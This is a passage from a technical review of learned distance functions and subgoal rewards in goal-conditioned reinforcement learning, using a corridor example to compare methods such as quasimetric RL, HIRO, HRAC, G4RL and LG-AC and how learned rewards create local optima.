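A second constraint is that moving into a wall must not reduce the distance to the goal. The method infers the walls' positions from where the recorded agents went. Straight-line distance violates this constraint at the closed end of the corridor, where it falls fastest straight up into the wall.

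| Dataset | Quasimetric RL | EikHiQRL | ReQRL | GAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 56% | 77% | 47% |
| Ant, large maze, exploratory data | 0% | 9% | 83% | 92% |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 3% | 63% | 89% | 82% |

In a giant maze with a simulated car, ReQRL reached the goal in 60% of attempts, compared with 40% for GAS, which joins recorded attempts by searching a graph, and 13% for EikHiQRL. ReQRL's agents also touched the walls less often than those of the other two quasimetric methods.

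The comparison with Quasimetric RL does not isolate the effect of the new constraints, because ReQRL and EikHiQRL also add a high-level policy that sets waypoints. ReQRL assumes that actions have fixed outcomes, so it does not solve the problem of chance. Yamada and colleagues tested ReQRL only on recorded data.

### The triangle inequality as a filter for subgoals

Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, do not need the distance to be accurate. They want to stop a two-level agent from learning subgoals that worked only by luck. When the agent learns from a recorded subgoal w, the method calculates the slack:

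slack = d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g).

This slack is the extra distance of going through w. On the way from the start of the corridor to the goal, the subgoal (6,0) has a slack of 3 + 8 − 11 = 0, and the closed end has a slack of 3 + 14 − 11 = 6. With the successor distances from the gust example, the ledge has a slack of about 60. The method gives less weight to subgoals with more slack. Because the network obeys the triangle inequality, slack is never negative and can only reduce a subgoal's weight.

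Bao and colleagues also replaced HIQL's high-level policy, which predicts subgoals with a single bell curve and so averages the alternatives. If half of the good subgoals are at (3,0) and half at (3,2), the average is (3,1), inside the wall. The new policy is a normalizing flow, a network that can keep the alternatives separate.

In a teleport maze with a ball, the flow alone raised success from 12% to 49%, and adding the slack weighting and a trained distance raised it to 54%. With an untrained distance network, success was 50%. On two of the five tasks in this comparison, the full method worked best with the slack weight set to zero. The flow therefore accounts for most of the gain, and the evidence that slack filters out luck is weak.

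### Value functions, not rewards

Quasimetric RL, the two distillation methods, Multistep Quasimetric Estimation and ReQRL use a quasimetric distance as a value function, which identifies the best action or waypoint for a policy. Wang and colleagues also used the distance to guide planners, and Bao and colleagues used it only to weight training examples. None of these experiments used it as a reward for another learner.

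Wang and colleagues note that Durugkar and colleagues derived a similar training objective for reward shaping in 2021. That objective uses a separate one-dimensional distance for each goal, which loses most of the quasimetric structure.

In theory, an exact distance would make an excellent reward, and its negative is the ideal potential for the shaping described earlier. An approximate distance can give different results as a reward than as a shaping potential. In the valve task of Hartikainen and colleagues, a learned distance worked only as a reward. Quasimetric methods succeed with a policy that minimises distance, but most of those that learn from recordings also train the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. An agent that explores on its own using a quasimetric reward would not have this constraint, and could reach states that the recordings do not cover.

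## Errors in learned distances

The theorems behind quasimetric networks assume complete data. In practice, a network learns from a sample, and errors in its learned distance can create local optima that the true distance does not have.

### False shortcuts

Suppose a network has learned every distance in the corridor correctly except the one from the closed end (0,0) to the goal (0,2), which it predicts as 1 step instead of 14. As with the symmetric distance in the previous section, the start then appears to be 4 steps from the goal, and the agent turns left.

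| Square | Steps to the goal | Steps with the false link | Move that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), closed end | 14 | 1 | up, into the wall |
| (3,0), start | 11 | 4 | left |
| (6,0), before the bend | 8 | 7 | left |
| (6,1), in the bend | 7 | 7 | up, along the route |
| (3,2), upper arm | 3 | 3 | left, along the route |

The error misdirects the agent on all seven squares of the lower arm. It shortens 28 of the 210 distances between different squares, namely those for every trip of eight or more steps toward the goal. If the agent's reward at every step is minus the learned distance to the goal, waiting at (0,0) earns more total reward than walking to the goal in any episode of up to 42 steps.

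A shortest-path search spreads a single error in this way because it minimizes the total distance. A quasimetric network does the same without any search, because its distances always obey the triangle inequality.

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, call such an error a "wormhole". Their agent stores observations from earlier attempts, learns the number of steps between them, and searches the resulting graph for waypoints. With 1,000 stored observations there are about a million ordered pairs, so if the network badly underestimates one pair in 100,000, the graph contains about ten wormholes. The researchers used three safeguards:

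- The network predicts a probability for each possible number of steps, with a last category for "this many or more". It can therefore represent a goal that the agent cannot reach, whose true value is minus infinity.
- The search ignores any link longer than a set limit.
- Several networks learn from the same data, and the search uses their largest or average prediction.

In simulated houses, the agent reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away. Without the probabilities, it did worse than a random policy. Using several networks raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away.

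In the corridor, suppose one of three networks predicts 1 step for the false link and the other two predict 14. Using the largest prediction removes the error. Using the average, 9.7, makes the left-hand route from the start 12.7 steps long, so the agent correctly turns right. From (2,0), however, the average makes the false route look slightly shorter, at 11.7 steps against 12. Eysenbach and colleagues saw little difference between the two rules in their experiments. Neither rule helps if all the networks make the same mistake.

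A limit on the length of links cannot remove a false link of length 1. It guards against long predictions, which are less reliable. Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that a strict limit often broke the graph into disconnected parts. They kept the long links and made them expensive instead. A link with a predicted length x at or above a threshold τ costs

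x × 1000^(x/τ).

Suppose the network predicts 7 steps for the 14-step trip from (0,0) to the goal. Without the penalty, the route through the closed end appears to take 10 steps, fewer than the true route. With τ = 5, the link has a weight of about 111,000, and the search returns the route of 11 single steps.

Applying this search to agents that had already finished training raised the success rate of HIQL, a two-level method, from 0% to 81% in a giant maze with a ball. In a giant maze with a simulated ant, the success rate rose from 1% to 79% with τ = 12 but stayed at 1% with τ = 48.

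Violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps among groups of three states whose predicted distances were all below the threshold, but more than 570 steps among all groups of three. The learned distances were therefore consistent at short range, and the penalty kept the search within that range. In the ball maze, straight-line distance did about as well as the learned distance (83% against 81%) because it is also reliable over short hops.

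### Places the training data leave out

Suppose a network learns distances in the corridor only from recordings of successful trips, which start at (3,0) and go right, so the recordings never include (0,0), (1,0) or (2,0). Suppose also that the network gives an unfamiliar square the distance of the nearest familiar one. For (0,0), that is the goal, which is two squares away through the wall, while the start is three squares away. The closed end therefore gets a distance of 0 and scores as well as the goal.

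An agent trained on a learned distance moves towards whatever scores well, including places that score well because the network is wrong. If the network is frozen, the agent can stay there indefinitely. Some methods freeze the network, including *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns from videos how far apart two images are in time and then uses its predictions for successive images as the agent's reward.

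Errors in a learned reward can cause rare but severe failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes agents trained against a frozen reward model, with ten runs for each simulated control task. In one run, the agent drove the predicted return far above anything it could achieve, while its true performance collapsed. The effect on the average was small and not significant.

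*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured a more regular failure. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer. Its initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The researchers then continued training with rewards from Robometer, a frozen network that estimates progress and success from camera images. The table gives changes in percentage points.

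| Reward during training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's estimate of success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's estimate of progress, with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The success rate alone showed steady improvement. Robometer also looked accurate, scoring successes above failures in about 85% of comparisons. But when the failures were attempts that opened the wrong drawer, it scored the successes higher only 54% of the time.

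Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer therefore scored far above the average attempt, and training made it more frequent. The closed end of the corridor attracts an untrained agent for the same reason. On a physical arm, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

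The researchers redrew the images of each attempt with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, and scored those images instead. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer openings rose by only 1.9. The method needs no human labels, but it needs a way to redraw the scene.

Another approach is to correct the network while the agent trains. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a network on expert videos to estimate how far an image lies between a first and a last image, with 0.5 meaning halfway. The network then also trains on the agent's own images, with 0.9 times its current estimate as the target. Ten such corrections, each fully learned, would shrink an estimate to 35% of its original value. Images that only the agent produces therefore lose their reward, while continued training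 on the expert videos maintains the estimates along the expert's path.

On six simulated arm tasks, this correction helped most with opening a door and hammering. On a simple reaching task, the agent succeeded early, but its performance then declined more than it did without the correction. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the correction kept penalizing the agent after its behavior already resembled the expert's.

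*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) looks for unfamiliar states by comparing a forward and a backward estimate of progress, which tend to diverge in such states. It divides their difference by their average and relies less on the estimated progress when the result is large. Estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.6, while 0.52 and 0.48 give 0.08. This comparison would not detect an error that both estimates share.

### Representations that still follow the straight line

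A network can have plenty of data about both sides of a wall and still learn too short a distance between them. Many contrastive agents score a goal by the straight-line distance between two vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal. The squares (0,0) and (0,2) have similar coordinates, so the network tends to give them similar vectors until it learns to separate them by the length of the corridor that connects them.

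Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers with Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, argue that this unrolling is one reason such agents need very deep networks in mazes. They instead measured the distance between the lists in hyperbolic space, a curved space that resembles ordinary space over short ranges and a branching tree over long ones. Routes in a maze have a similar pattern, since many share a corridor before they separate.

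In a U-shaped maze with a simulated ant, the researchers examined pairs of goals at similar straight-line distances whose routes differed in length by at least 10 units. A network that used only straight-line distance would order about half of these pairs correctly. Hyperbolic networks ordered them correctly more often than ordinary ones. The researchers also tested positions where a wall blocked the straight line to the goal. There, the ordinary networks' scores tended to rise fastest towards the wall.

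The bias also appeared in behavior. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated humanoid, an ordinary agent with 16-layer networks ran at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal region and fell, which ended the episode. The hyperbolic agent walked around the corner and stood at the goal. In 2025, Kevin Wang and colleagues had trained ordinary networks of up to 1,024 layers and presented a similar vault as a new capability. The vault reaches the goal, so a reward for arrival alone would not discourage it.

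Hyperbolic agents with 64 layers trained more than 12 times faster than ordinary agents with 1,024 layers and spent about 240 steps at the goal, compared with about 100. But time at the goal depends on balance as well as navigation. The ordinary agents that Klein and colleagues trained usually fell within 90 steps, even when the goal was in the same corridor. Goals behind the inner wall remained difficult for both kinds of agent. Klein and colleagues suspect that trying to take the shortcut kept the ordinary agents from learning to walk steadily.

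The ant experiments give clearer evidence, because all the test goals in their U-shaped mazes were far away. In one of these mazes, a hyperbolic agent with 4 layers matched ordinary agents with 16 or 32 layers. In an open arena, where the best route is a straight line, the hyperbolic humanoid did worse until the researchers made the space almost flat. Hyperbolic distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot represent a drop that an agent can go down but not back up.

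Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, kept the ordinary distance but gave the policy the direction and distance to the goal in the learned space, instead of the goal's coordinates, which point through the wall. During training, the agent also heads for places it has visited before. The method had a higher final success rate than plain contrastive learning on seven of nine tasks. The largest gain was from 4% to 55% on a pushing task, but success fell from 23% to 13% on a task where an ant had to move a ball.

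A further test of the learned distances used a U-shaped maze where the shortest routes could be calculated. It covered 2,336 pairs of positions for which heading straight for the goal conflicts with the best first move. Moving in the direction that reduced the learned distance fastest was a correct first move on 64.7% of these pairs for contrastive learning and 70.9% for the new method. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, and both methods were wrong on roughly a third of the pairs.

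The new method's distances agreed much better with the route distances overall, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.47. But average success during training in this maze was the same, at about 85%, so better distances did not explain control performance there. The policies still followed the direction they received: in another U-shaped maze, reversing that direction cut success from 45.8% to 0.2%.

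### Good enough to describe a goal

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) represents a goal by its temporal distances from all other states. In the corridor, the goal's list of distances counts down from 14 to 0, and the closed end's list counts up from 0 to 14. The two squares are next to each other by straight-line distance, but their lists differ as much as any two in the corridor.

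In practice, the method trains a value function of the form ψ(s)·φ(g) and uses φ(g) as the description of the goal. A second value function, without this restricted form, then guides the policy. The method averaged 41% success on 13 tasks, compared with 34% for policies that received the goal in its original form.

The researchers also tested whether a policy could learn directly from the distance function. The table gives success rates in percent.

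| Task | Policy from the distance function | Policy from a second value function |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 58 | 28 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 17 | 28 |
| Ant moving a ball | 16 | 21 |
| Arm, two cubes | 42 | 49 |
| Arm, household scene | 50 | 71 |
| Arm, button puzzle | 13 | 24 |

The direct policy did worse on five of the six tasks. Park and colleagues explain that the restricted form can capture enough to describe a goal but too little to control a body. An ant's position may be enough to describe a goal in the maze, but choosing its next movement requires its joint angles. They do not explain why the large ant maze was an exception.

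A learned distance can order states well and still be useless for choosing moves. Suppose a network gives the goal the correct distance but, starting from the closed end of the corridor, swaps the distances within each of seven pairs of neighbouring squares. The rank correlation with the true distances is 0.975. But (4,0) has a distance of 9, while the squares on either side have 12 and 10, so an agent that always chooses the smallest distance will bump into the wall at (4,0) forever. ChronoSRL's learned distance also ranked positions well but could not guide a policy.

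### Checking a distance before rewarding it

If a designer can divide the environment into a grid, a shortest-path search gives true distances to compare with the learned ones. Checking short and long trips separately can reveal long-range errors that one overall correlation hides. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) made this kind of comparison for distances between a world model's internal representations. In a medium-sized ball maze, their rank correlation with the true number of steps was 0.82 for goals within 5 blocks and 0.27 over the whole range.

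Comparisons of learned distances should also include pairs of positions for which straight-line distance is misleading. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) used two connected rooms to compare pairs in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall, matched by straight-line distance. A learned temporal distance was 24% longer across the wall, while the squared distance between internal representations was 4% shorter. A planner reached 98% of distant goals with the temporal distance and 26% with the squared distance.

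A third measure, the straight-line distance between positions decoded from the representations, matched the actual straight-line distance almost perfectly. The planner reached 88% of the goals with it. Selecting a reward by how well it matched straight-line distance would therefore have led to a worse one.

Without a map, a designer can check whether the agent reaches the goals that the network predicts are close. Eysenbach and colleagues found that this agreement between prediction and behaviour was 22% higher for their distances than for those an earlier method learned from a random policy. In a maze small enough to test every square, the designer can also look for squares, other than the goal, that have no neighbour with a smaller learned distance. This test finds both the trap at (4,0) and the false link at (0,0).

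The reward should be checked separately on the agent's own failures. Luo and colleagues compute rewards for attempts by the initial policy, group the attempts by outcome, and compare each wrong outcome's average reward with that of the attempts it could replace. If the wrong outcome's average is higher, training should make that outcome more common. They used this to predict which of three arrangements of cubes would lead a robot to stack the wrong cube. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and removed them in the other two.

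These checks cover only the states the designer tests, and a learning agent keeps finding new ones. The distance must therefore be trained on fresh data from the agent's own attempts. Completed trips alone cannot correct the distance from a trap the agent never leaves, so training must also raise the distance to goals the agent fails to reach, as ChronoSRL does, or lower the estimated progress, as *PROGRESSOR* does.

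A drawback of frequent updates is that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. An agent that reuses old attempts has to recalculate their rewards with the new distance. According to Bahrpeyma, it is unresolved how the speed at which a reward adapts relates to the agent's stability.

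## Rewards for reaching subgoals

Straight-line and learned distances are both most reliable over short ranges. An agent that moves from one subgoal to the next needs them only over those ranges, as long as the path to each subgoal is short. If a subgoal lies just behind a wall, the low-level policy faces the same local optimum as in the corridor, on a smaller scale.

### Minus the distance to the subgoal

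Many two-level agents use the low-level reward of HIRO, a method that Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Every c steps, the high-level policy looks at the state s and outputs a displacement g, so the subgoal is the point s + g. After each step to a new state s′, the low-level policy receives

r = −‖s + g − s′‖,

which is minus the straight-line distance from s′ to the subgoal. The displacement then becomes s + g − s′, so that the subgoal stays in place while the agent moves. In the corridor, "three right and one up" turns into "two right and one up" after a step to the right.

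Suppose the corridor agent gets a new subgoal every five steps. The table compares two subgoals the high-level policy might choose at the start.

| Subgoal | Straight-line distance | Steps by the route | Five-step reward for following the route | Five-step reward for staying at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2), upper arm | 2.00 | 8 | −14.83 | −10.00 |
| (6,1), in the bend | 3.16 | 4 | −4.65 | −15.81 |

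With (3,2) as the subgoal, the agent does best by standing still under the wall, so it has not moved when the high-level policy acts again five steps later. With (6,1) as the subgoal, every step lowers the distance, from 3.16 to 2.24, 1.41, 1 and finally 0. The useful subgoal is therefore the one that is farther away in a straight line.

Whether the detour is better than waiting also depends on the time allowed. If the agent had nine steps to reach (3,2), the total penalty would be 17.83 for walking there and 18 for waiting, so the detour would be slightly better. HIRO's low-level critic calculates values as if the subgoal stayed in place beyond the c steps, so an accurate critic with γ = 0.99 would assign the detour a higher value than waiting even when c is 5. But no five-step attempt from the start reaches (3,2), so the critic would have to learn the detour's value by combining attempts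 that began closer to it.

The high-level policy can learn to avoid subgoals behind walls, because it receives the task's own reward and those subgoals bring none. Learning is harder because the low-level policy keeps changing, so a subgoal that failed earlier in training may work later. Nachum and colleagues therefore replace the subgoals in old records before the high-level policy learns from them. From ten candidates, they choose the subgoal for which the current low-level policy would most probably have taken the recorded actions.

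Averaged over ten runs with the simulated ant, HIRO's best policy within 10 million steps reached the far end of a U-shaped maze in 99% of attempts. It succeeded in 92% of attempts at Ant Push, where an agent that heads straight for the target pushes a block into its own path, and in 66% at Ant Fall, where the agent has to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. When the researchers measured distance in a learned representation instead of raw positions, the agent failed completely on all three tasks. They explain that raw positions give the low-level policy a useful signal from the first step of training, before any representation has formed.

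A good high-level policy can thus compensate for the weakness of the low-level reward, but it has to learn where the walls are by trial and error. In the harder ant maze that Trott and colleagues used to test Sibling Rivalry, a two-level agent with plain distance rewards at both levels failed in all five runs.

### Keeping subgoals within reach

HRAC, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) presented in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, leaves HIRO's low-level reward alone and restricts the choice of subgoals. The high-level policy should choose only subgoals that the agent can reach within k steps, before the next one arrives. The researchers measure this with the shortest transition distance:

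d(s₁, s₂) = the minimum over all policies of the average number of steps until the agent first reaches s₂ from s₁.

With k = 5, the allowed subgoals at the start of the corridor are the nine squares from (0,0) around to (6,2). The square (3,2) is eight steps away, so it is excluded.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this restriction does not lower the best achievable performance. Suppose the high-level policy picks a distant subgoal. The agent can take only k steps along the shortest route before it receives a new subgoal, so the high-level policy could instead pick the state the agent will reach after those k steps. The first part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so an optimal low-level policy takes the same k actions for either subgoal. In the corridor, a perfect low-level policy takes the same five steps for (6,2) as for (3,2).

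The proof assumes that every action has a fixed outcome, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the low-level policy already takes shortest routes. The last assumption is strong for a policy that learns from straight-line distance. Such a policy stands still when its subgoal is (3,2) but walks when its subgoal is (6,2), because each of the five steps to (6,2) lowers the distance. The theorem guarantees that the restriction does not harm a perfect low-level policy, and in the corridor the restriction also helps an imperfect one.

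In the journal version, *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to actions with random outcomes. With random outcomes, the restriction can lower the value of the best policy, but only by a bounded amount that depends on the environment's transitions. They also had to widen the set of allowed subgoals to include any state the agent has some chance of reaching within k steps. In the earlier corridor with a gust of wind, an agent waiting at the start needs 100 steps on average to land on the ledge, but the ledge belongs to the wider set because the agent may land there on the first step.

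In practice the shortest transition distance is unknown, and learning it exactly is about as hard as the whole task. HRAC only needs to determine whether two states are within k steps of each other. It keeps a table of visited states and marks a pair as adjacent if the agent has ever travelled between them in k steps or fewer. The table includes trips made by policies from every stage of training, so one quick trip is enough even if most were slow. A network then learns to place adjacent states close together and other states at least a margin farther apart, so it can also be applied to states that are not in the table. For tasks with continuous movement, the researchers divided the floor into 1 × 1 unit cells.

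A hard limit on subgoal distance would be difficult to train with, so the high-level policy instead receives a penalty proportional to max(d/k − 1, 0) for choosing a subgoal d steps away. With k = 5, the penalty is zero for the subgoal (6,1), 0.6 units for (3,2), and 1.2 units for the goal itself, which is 11 steps away.

The researchers tested HRAC on two grid worlds and three ant tasks, with five runs each. It matched HIRO in a maze with a dense reward. On the other four tasks, it learned faster and scored higher than every other method. A version with the true adjacency table did no better, so the learned table was accurate enough. A version that trained the network directly on pairs from recorded attempts, without a table, did much worse. HRAC also kept most of its performance when the researchers added random noise to the ant's position at every step.

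Even when a subgoal is only a few steps away, the straight-line distance to it can rise along the way. From (5,0), the subgoal (5,2) is four steps away round the bend, so it is allowed, but the first step raises the distance from 2 to 2.24. Over five steps, the distances add up to 4.65 if the agent walks there and 10 if it stands still, so the best policy is to go. An agent that takes the first step and then stops does worse than one that never moves. In this corridor with k = 5, walking beats waiting for every allowed subgoal, and the remaining trap is one or two steps deep. It could be deeper with thicker walls or a larger k.

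### A bonus for closeness on a graph

HRAC changes the subgoals but keeps the distance-based reward. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward with a second measure of closeness. Its method, G4RL, builds a graph as the agent explores. A state becomes a new node if it differs enough from all existing nodes, and the weight of an edge is the number of times the agent has moved from one of its nodes to the other. A network E then learns to map each state to a vector, so that the dot product of two states' vectors matches the weight of the edge between them, divided by the largest weight in the graph.

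The dot product enters the rewards at both levels:

low level: −‖s′ − g‖² + α × E(s′)·E(g),

high level: task reward + β × E(s)·E(g).

Here s is the state in which the high-level policy chooses the subgoal g, and α and β set the size of the bonuses. The low-level policy gets more reward when the agent is near the subgoal on the graph, and the high-level policy gets more reward when it chooses a subgoal near the agent.

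How much this helps with a wall depends on how the network generalises. In the corridor, the start and (3,2) share no edge, so their target value is 0, as it is for every other pair of squares more than one step apart. A network that matched its targets exactly would give the agent at the start no sign that (6,2) is nearer to (3,2) than the start is. Any longer-range guidance comes from errors in matching the targets, which arise because the network has to compress the whole graph into short lists.

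The high-level bonus brings a different risk because the agent collects it for every nearby subgoal, wherever that subgoal leads. A high-level policy that sends the agent back and forth between (3,0) and (2,0) would keep collecting bonuses, so β has to stay small relative to the task reward. The researchers list the need to tune these weights carefully as a limitation.

Adding G4RL to four two-level methods, including HIRO and HRAC, improved all of them in averages over 20 runs per method. Most of the gain came from the high-level bonus, especially on tasks with sparse rewards, while the low-level bonus alone had a limited effect. This suggests that choosing better subgoals mattered more than measuring the distance to them better. Training took about twice as long, mainly because the method compares each new state with every node. Comparing only every fifth or tenth state saved much of that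 time and lowered success only slightly.

G4RL's graph is undirected, so it treats every move as reversible. If the agent could drop from the goal square to the closed end of the corridor but not climb back, G4RL would still record the two squares as neighbours in both directions. Success still rose in Ant Push and Ant Fall, where a wrong push can't be undone, though the researchers say such environments need more testing.

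### Rewards along a list of subgoals

A planner can also supply a whole list of subgoals at once. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, August 2026) compared several ways to train a policy with such a list. The policy receives only the final goal and works without a planner after training, so the planner can use a map that only the simulator has.

Let C(s) be the number of subgoals left on the planner's list from state s, counting the final goal. In the corridor the list might be (6,0), (6,2), (3,2) and (0,2), so C is 4 at the start. It is also 4 at the closed end, so the agent gains nothing by going there. The researchers compared five methods, all built on SAC with hindsight relabelling:

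- SAC with the sparse reward alone, which is 1 on arrival at the final goal.
- Potential-based shaping with the potential −C(s), which adds C(s) − γC(s′) at each step, or C(s) if the step ends the episode.
- Plain progress, which adds C(s) − C(s′), without the discount factor and without a special rule for the end of an episode.
- RIS, a method from 2021 that adds no reward. It penalizes the policy for choosing different actions for the final goal than it would choose for the subgoal in the middle of the list.
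- LG-AC, the researchers' own method, whose critic estimates a separate value for each subgoal.

The two shaping rewards look nearly the same but differ greatly for a fall. The table shows how much each one adds in a single step when four subgoals are left and γ = 0.99.

| What happens in the step | Potential-based shaping | Plain progress |
|---|---|---|
| The robot falls and the episode ends | 4.00 | 0 |
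| The robot reaches the next subgoal | 1.03 | 1 |
| The robot stands still | 0.04 | 0 |
| The robot slips back behind an earlier subgoal | −0.95 | −1 |

The reward of 4 for falling is the terminal-state bonus described earlier. The guarantee for potential-based shaping still holds, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 4 whether the robot stands still, falls or walks to the goal. Standing still forever earns 0.04 per step, and falling earns the full 4 at once. Walking to a goal 100 steps away also earns the sparse reward, which is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 0.37, after discounting. Walking is therefore best, but its return is only 4.37, compared with 4 for standing still or falling.

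Early in training, the critic's estimates do not reflect these totals. The critic can learn the value of falling from a single step, because nothing follows a fall. It needs many updates to learn that standing still is worth 4, because that value builds up from rewards of 0.04 per step, and it can learn the value of walking only once the robot can walk. Until then, it values a fall about a hundred times as highly as standing still and four times as highly as reaching the next subgoal. The policy therefore learns to fall, and its attempts become too short for the critic to learn the other values.

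The robots in the experiments behaved accordingly. The five tasks were:

- *Dubins Hallway*, in which a car that cannot turn on the spot drives through a small maze
- *SnakeMaze5*, in which a ball rolls through a winding maze fast enough that it has to brake before corners
- *AntMaze*, a maze for the ant
- *GC-Hopper*, in which a one-legged robot has to reach a given point along a line
- *GC-Walker*, the same task for a two-legged robot

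In the last three tasks, the episode ends if the robot falls. In the two mazes for the car and the ball, it ends only when the agent reaches the goal. The main comparison used 30 runs per method and task. The percentages below come from the search for each method's batch size, which used ten runs per setting and did not include LG-AC.

| Task | Sparse reward | Potential-based shaping | Plain progress | RIS |
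|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins Hallway | 90% | 40% | 90% | 100% |
| SnakeMaze5 | 38% | 24% | 98% | 100% |
| AntMaze | 30% | 0% | 49% | 73% |
| GC-Hopper | 18% | 0% | 75% | 37% |
| GC-Walker | 0% | 0% | 83% | 22% |

Potential-based shaping did worse than no shaping on four tasks and tied at zero on the fifth. It never succeeded on the three tasks with falls. The car and the ball cannot fall, so on those tasks the two shaping rewards differ only in the discount factor. Potential-based shaping succeeded 40% of the time with the car and 24% with the ball, against 90% and 98% for the other shaping reward. Serris and colleagues blame the small reward for standing still, which a car stuck against a wall keeps collecting until time runs out. But when Khabibullaev and Dandekar turned the same kind of reward into a penalty on their wall grid, the agents that had failed there still failed, so this reward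 may not be the whole explanation.

Plain progress rewards remove both side effects but lose the guarantee. The corridor formula for progress rewards still applies. With discounting, early progress is worth more than late progress, so the reward favours more speed than the task requires. A robot that falls also keeps the reward it has already earned. Suppose a robot can either move carefully, reaching a subgoal every 30 steps until it arrives at the goal, or rush, reaching a subgoal every 10 steps and falling just after the third. The table gives the discounted total reward for each.

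| Reward | Careful walk to the goal | Rush and fall | Fall at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse plus potential-based shaping | 4.30 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Sparse plus plain progress | 2.31 | 2.49 | 0 |

With plain progress, the robot earns the most by rushing and falling, although it never reaches the goal. If the careful walk took 25 steps per subgoal, it would earn 2.61, again more than rushing, so rushing earns more only when it is much faster. This problem doesn't seem to have affected the hopper or the walker, on which plain progress did best of all the methods. On AntMaze, plain progress did worse than RIS and varied a lot between runs, and the researchers do not explain why.

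### Copying the action for a subgoal

RIS is based on the idea that the first move towards a distant goal is usually also the first move towards a subgoal on the way. This holds in the corridor, where an agent at the start can imitate its own behavior for the subgoal (6,2) without using any distance, and so goes right, which is also the way to (0,2). RIS reached nearly every goal in the two mazes for the car and the ball, and did better than plain progress in AntMaze.

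The idea fails when a subgoal specifies only part of a state. For the hopper, a subgoal is a position along a line and leaves out speed and balance. The quickest way to reach a point one metre ahead can be a leap that the robot cannot land, and a robot that copies this leap on the way to a goal six metres ahead soon falls. Serris and colleagues show trained RIS agents doing this. HIRO includes the limbs in its subgoals, which avoids the problem in principle, but the high-level policy then has to choose many more numbers.

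LG-AC keeps the subgoals as rewards but counts each one separately. Its critic takes the policy's final goal and one subgoal from the list as inputs, and estimates the discounted chance of reaching that subgoal before the episode ends. The policy chooses actions that maximise the sum of these estimates over the list. Because each subgoal counts once, the critic doesn't need the whole list as an input, and hindsight relabelling works for every subgoal.

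Subgoal rewards give the agent a larger signal. With the four subgoals, the shortest route through the corridor earns a reward of 1 at steps 3, 5, 8 and 11, for a total discounted return of 3.78. A wrong first step delays all four rewards by two steps and lowers the return by 0.075, compared with 0.018 under the sparse reward. The critic's estimates are also most accurate for the nearest subgoals, and these estimates are available long before the agent first reaches the goal.

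LG-AC was close to the best method on every task. Its mean success over the five tasks was clearly higher than that of RIS and plain progress, though the three medians were similar. It also avoided the hopper's leap, since the policy has to be able to reach the later subgoals as well. But like plain progress, it can change which policy is best, because it scores the careful walk 2.01 and the rush that ends in a fall 2.49.

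Serris and colleagues wrote the planner by hand and gave every method the same correct list of subgoals, so that differences in success would come from the reward. They did not test a planner that makes mistakes or learns along with the policy. A list with a subgoal behind a wall would mislead both plain progress and LG-AC. LG-AC also does more computation per update, with between 2.4 and 5.1 subgoals for each recorded step, so the researchers tuned the batch sizes of the other methods.

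### Shaping the choice of subgoals

*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to the high-level policy to encourage it to choose subgoals that the low-level policy reaches reliably. A network predicts the distribution of the agent's state c steps after it receives a subgoal, as a mixture of Gaussians. The potential is the total variance of this distribution multiplied by a negative constant, so subgoals with more predictable outcomes have a higher potential.

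The outcome of setting a subgoal can be predictable even if the agent never reaches that subgoal. If the corridor agent stands still whenever its subgoal is (3,2), the outcome is perfectly predictable, and this useless subgoal has the highest possible potential. S3 runs on top of HRAC, whose adjacency penalty discourages such a subgoal. Srivastava and Jerath checked for this kind of collapse in Ant Push and found that the agent's predicted positions moved towards the subgoals during training instead of staying where they began.

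The researchers claim that the shaping reward leaves the best high-level policy unchanged, based on the theorem of Ng and colleagues and its extension to potentials that depend on actions. The formula in the text fits the theorem, with a discount factor before the new potential. The published algorithm omits the discount factor and does not set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. As a result, the shaping rewards no longer cancel exactly, and the variance of the last subgoal remains as a penalty. The effect is probably small because the researchers keep the shaping reward small compared with the task reward, but the guarantee does not cover the algorithm as written.

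The table gives success rates over five runs of 5 million steps, next to the results that Nachum and colleagues reported for HIRO.

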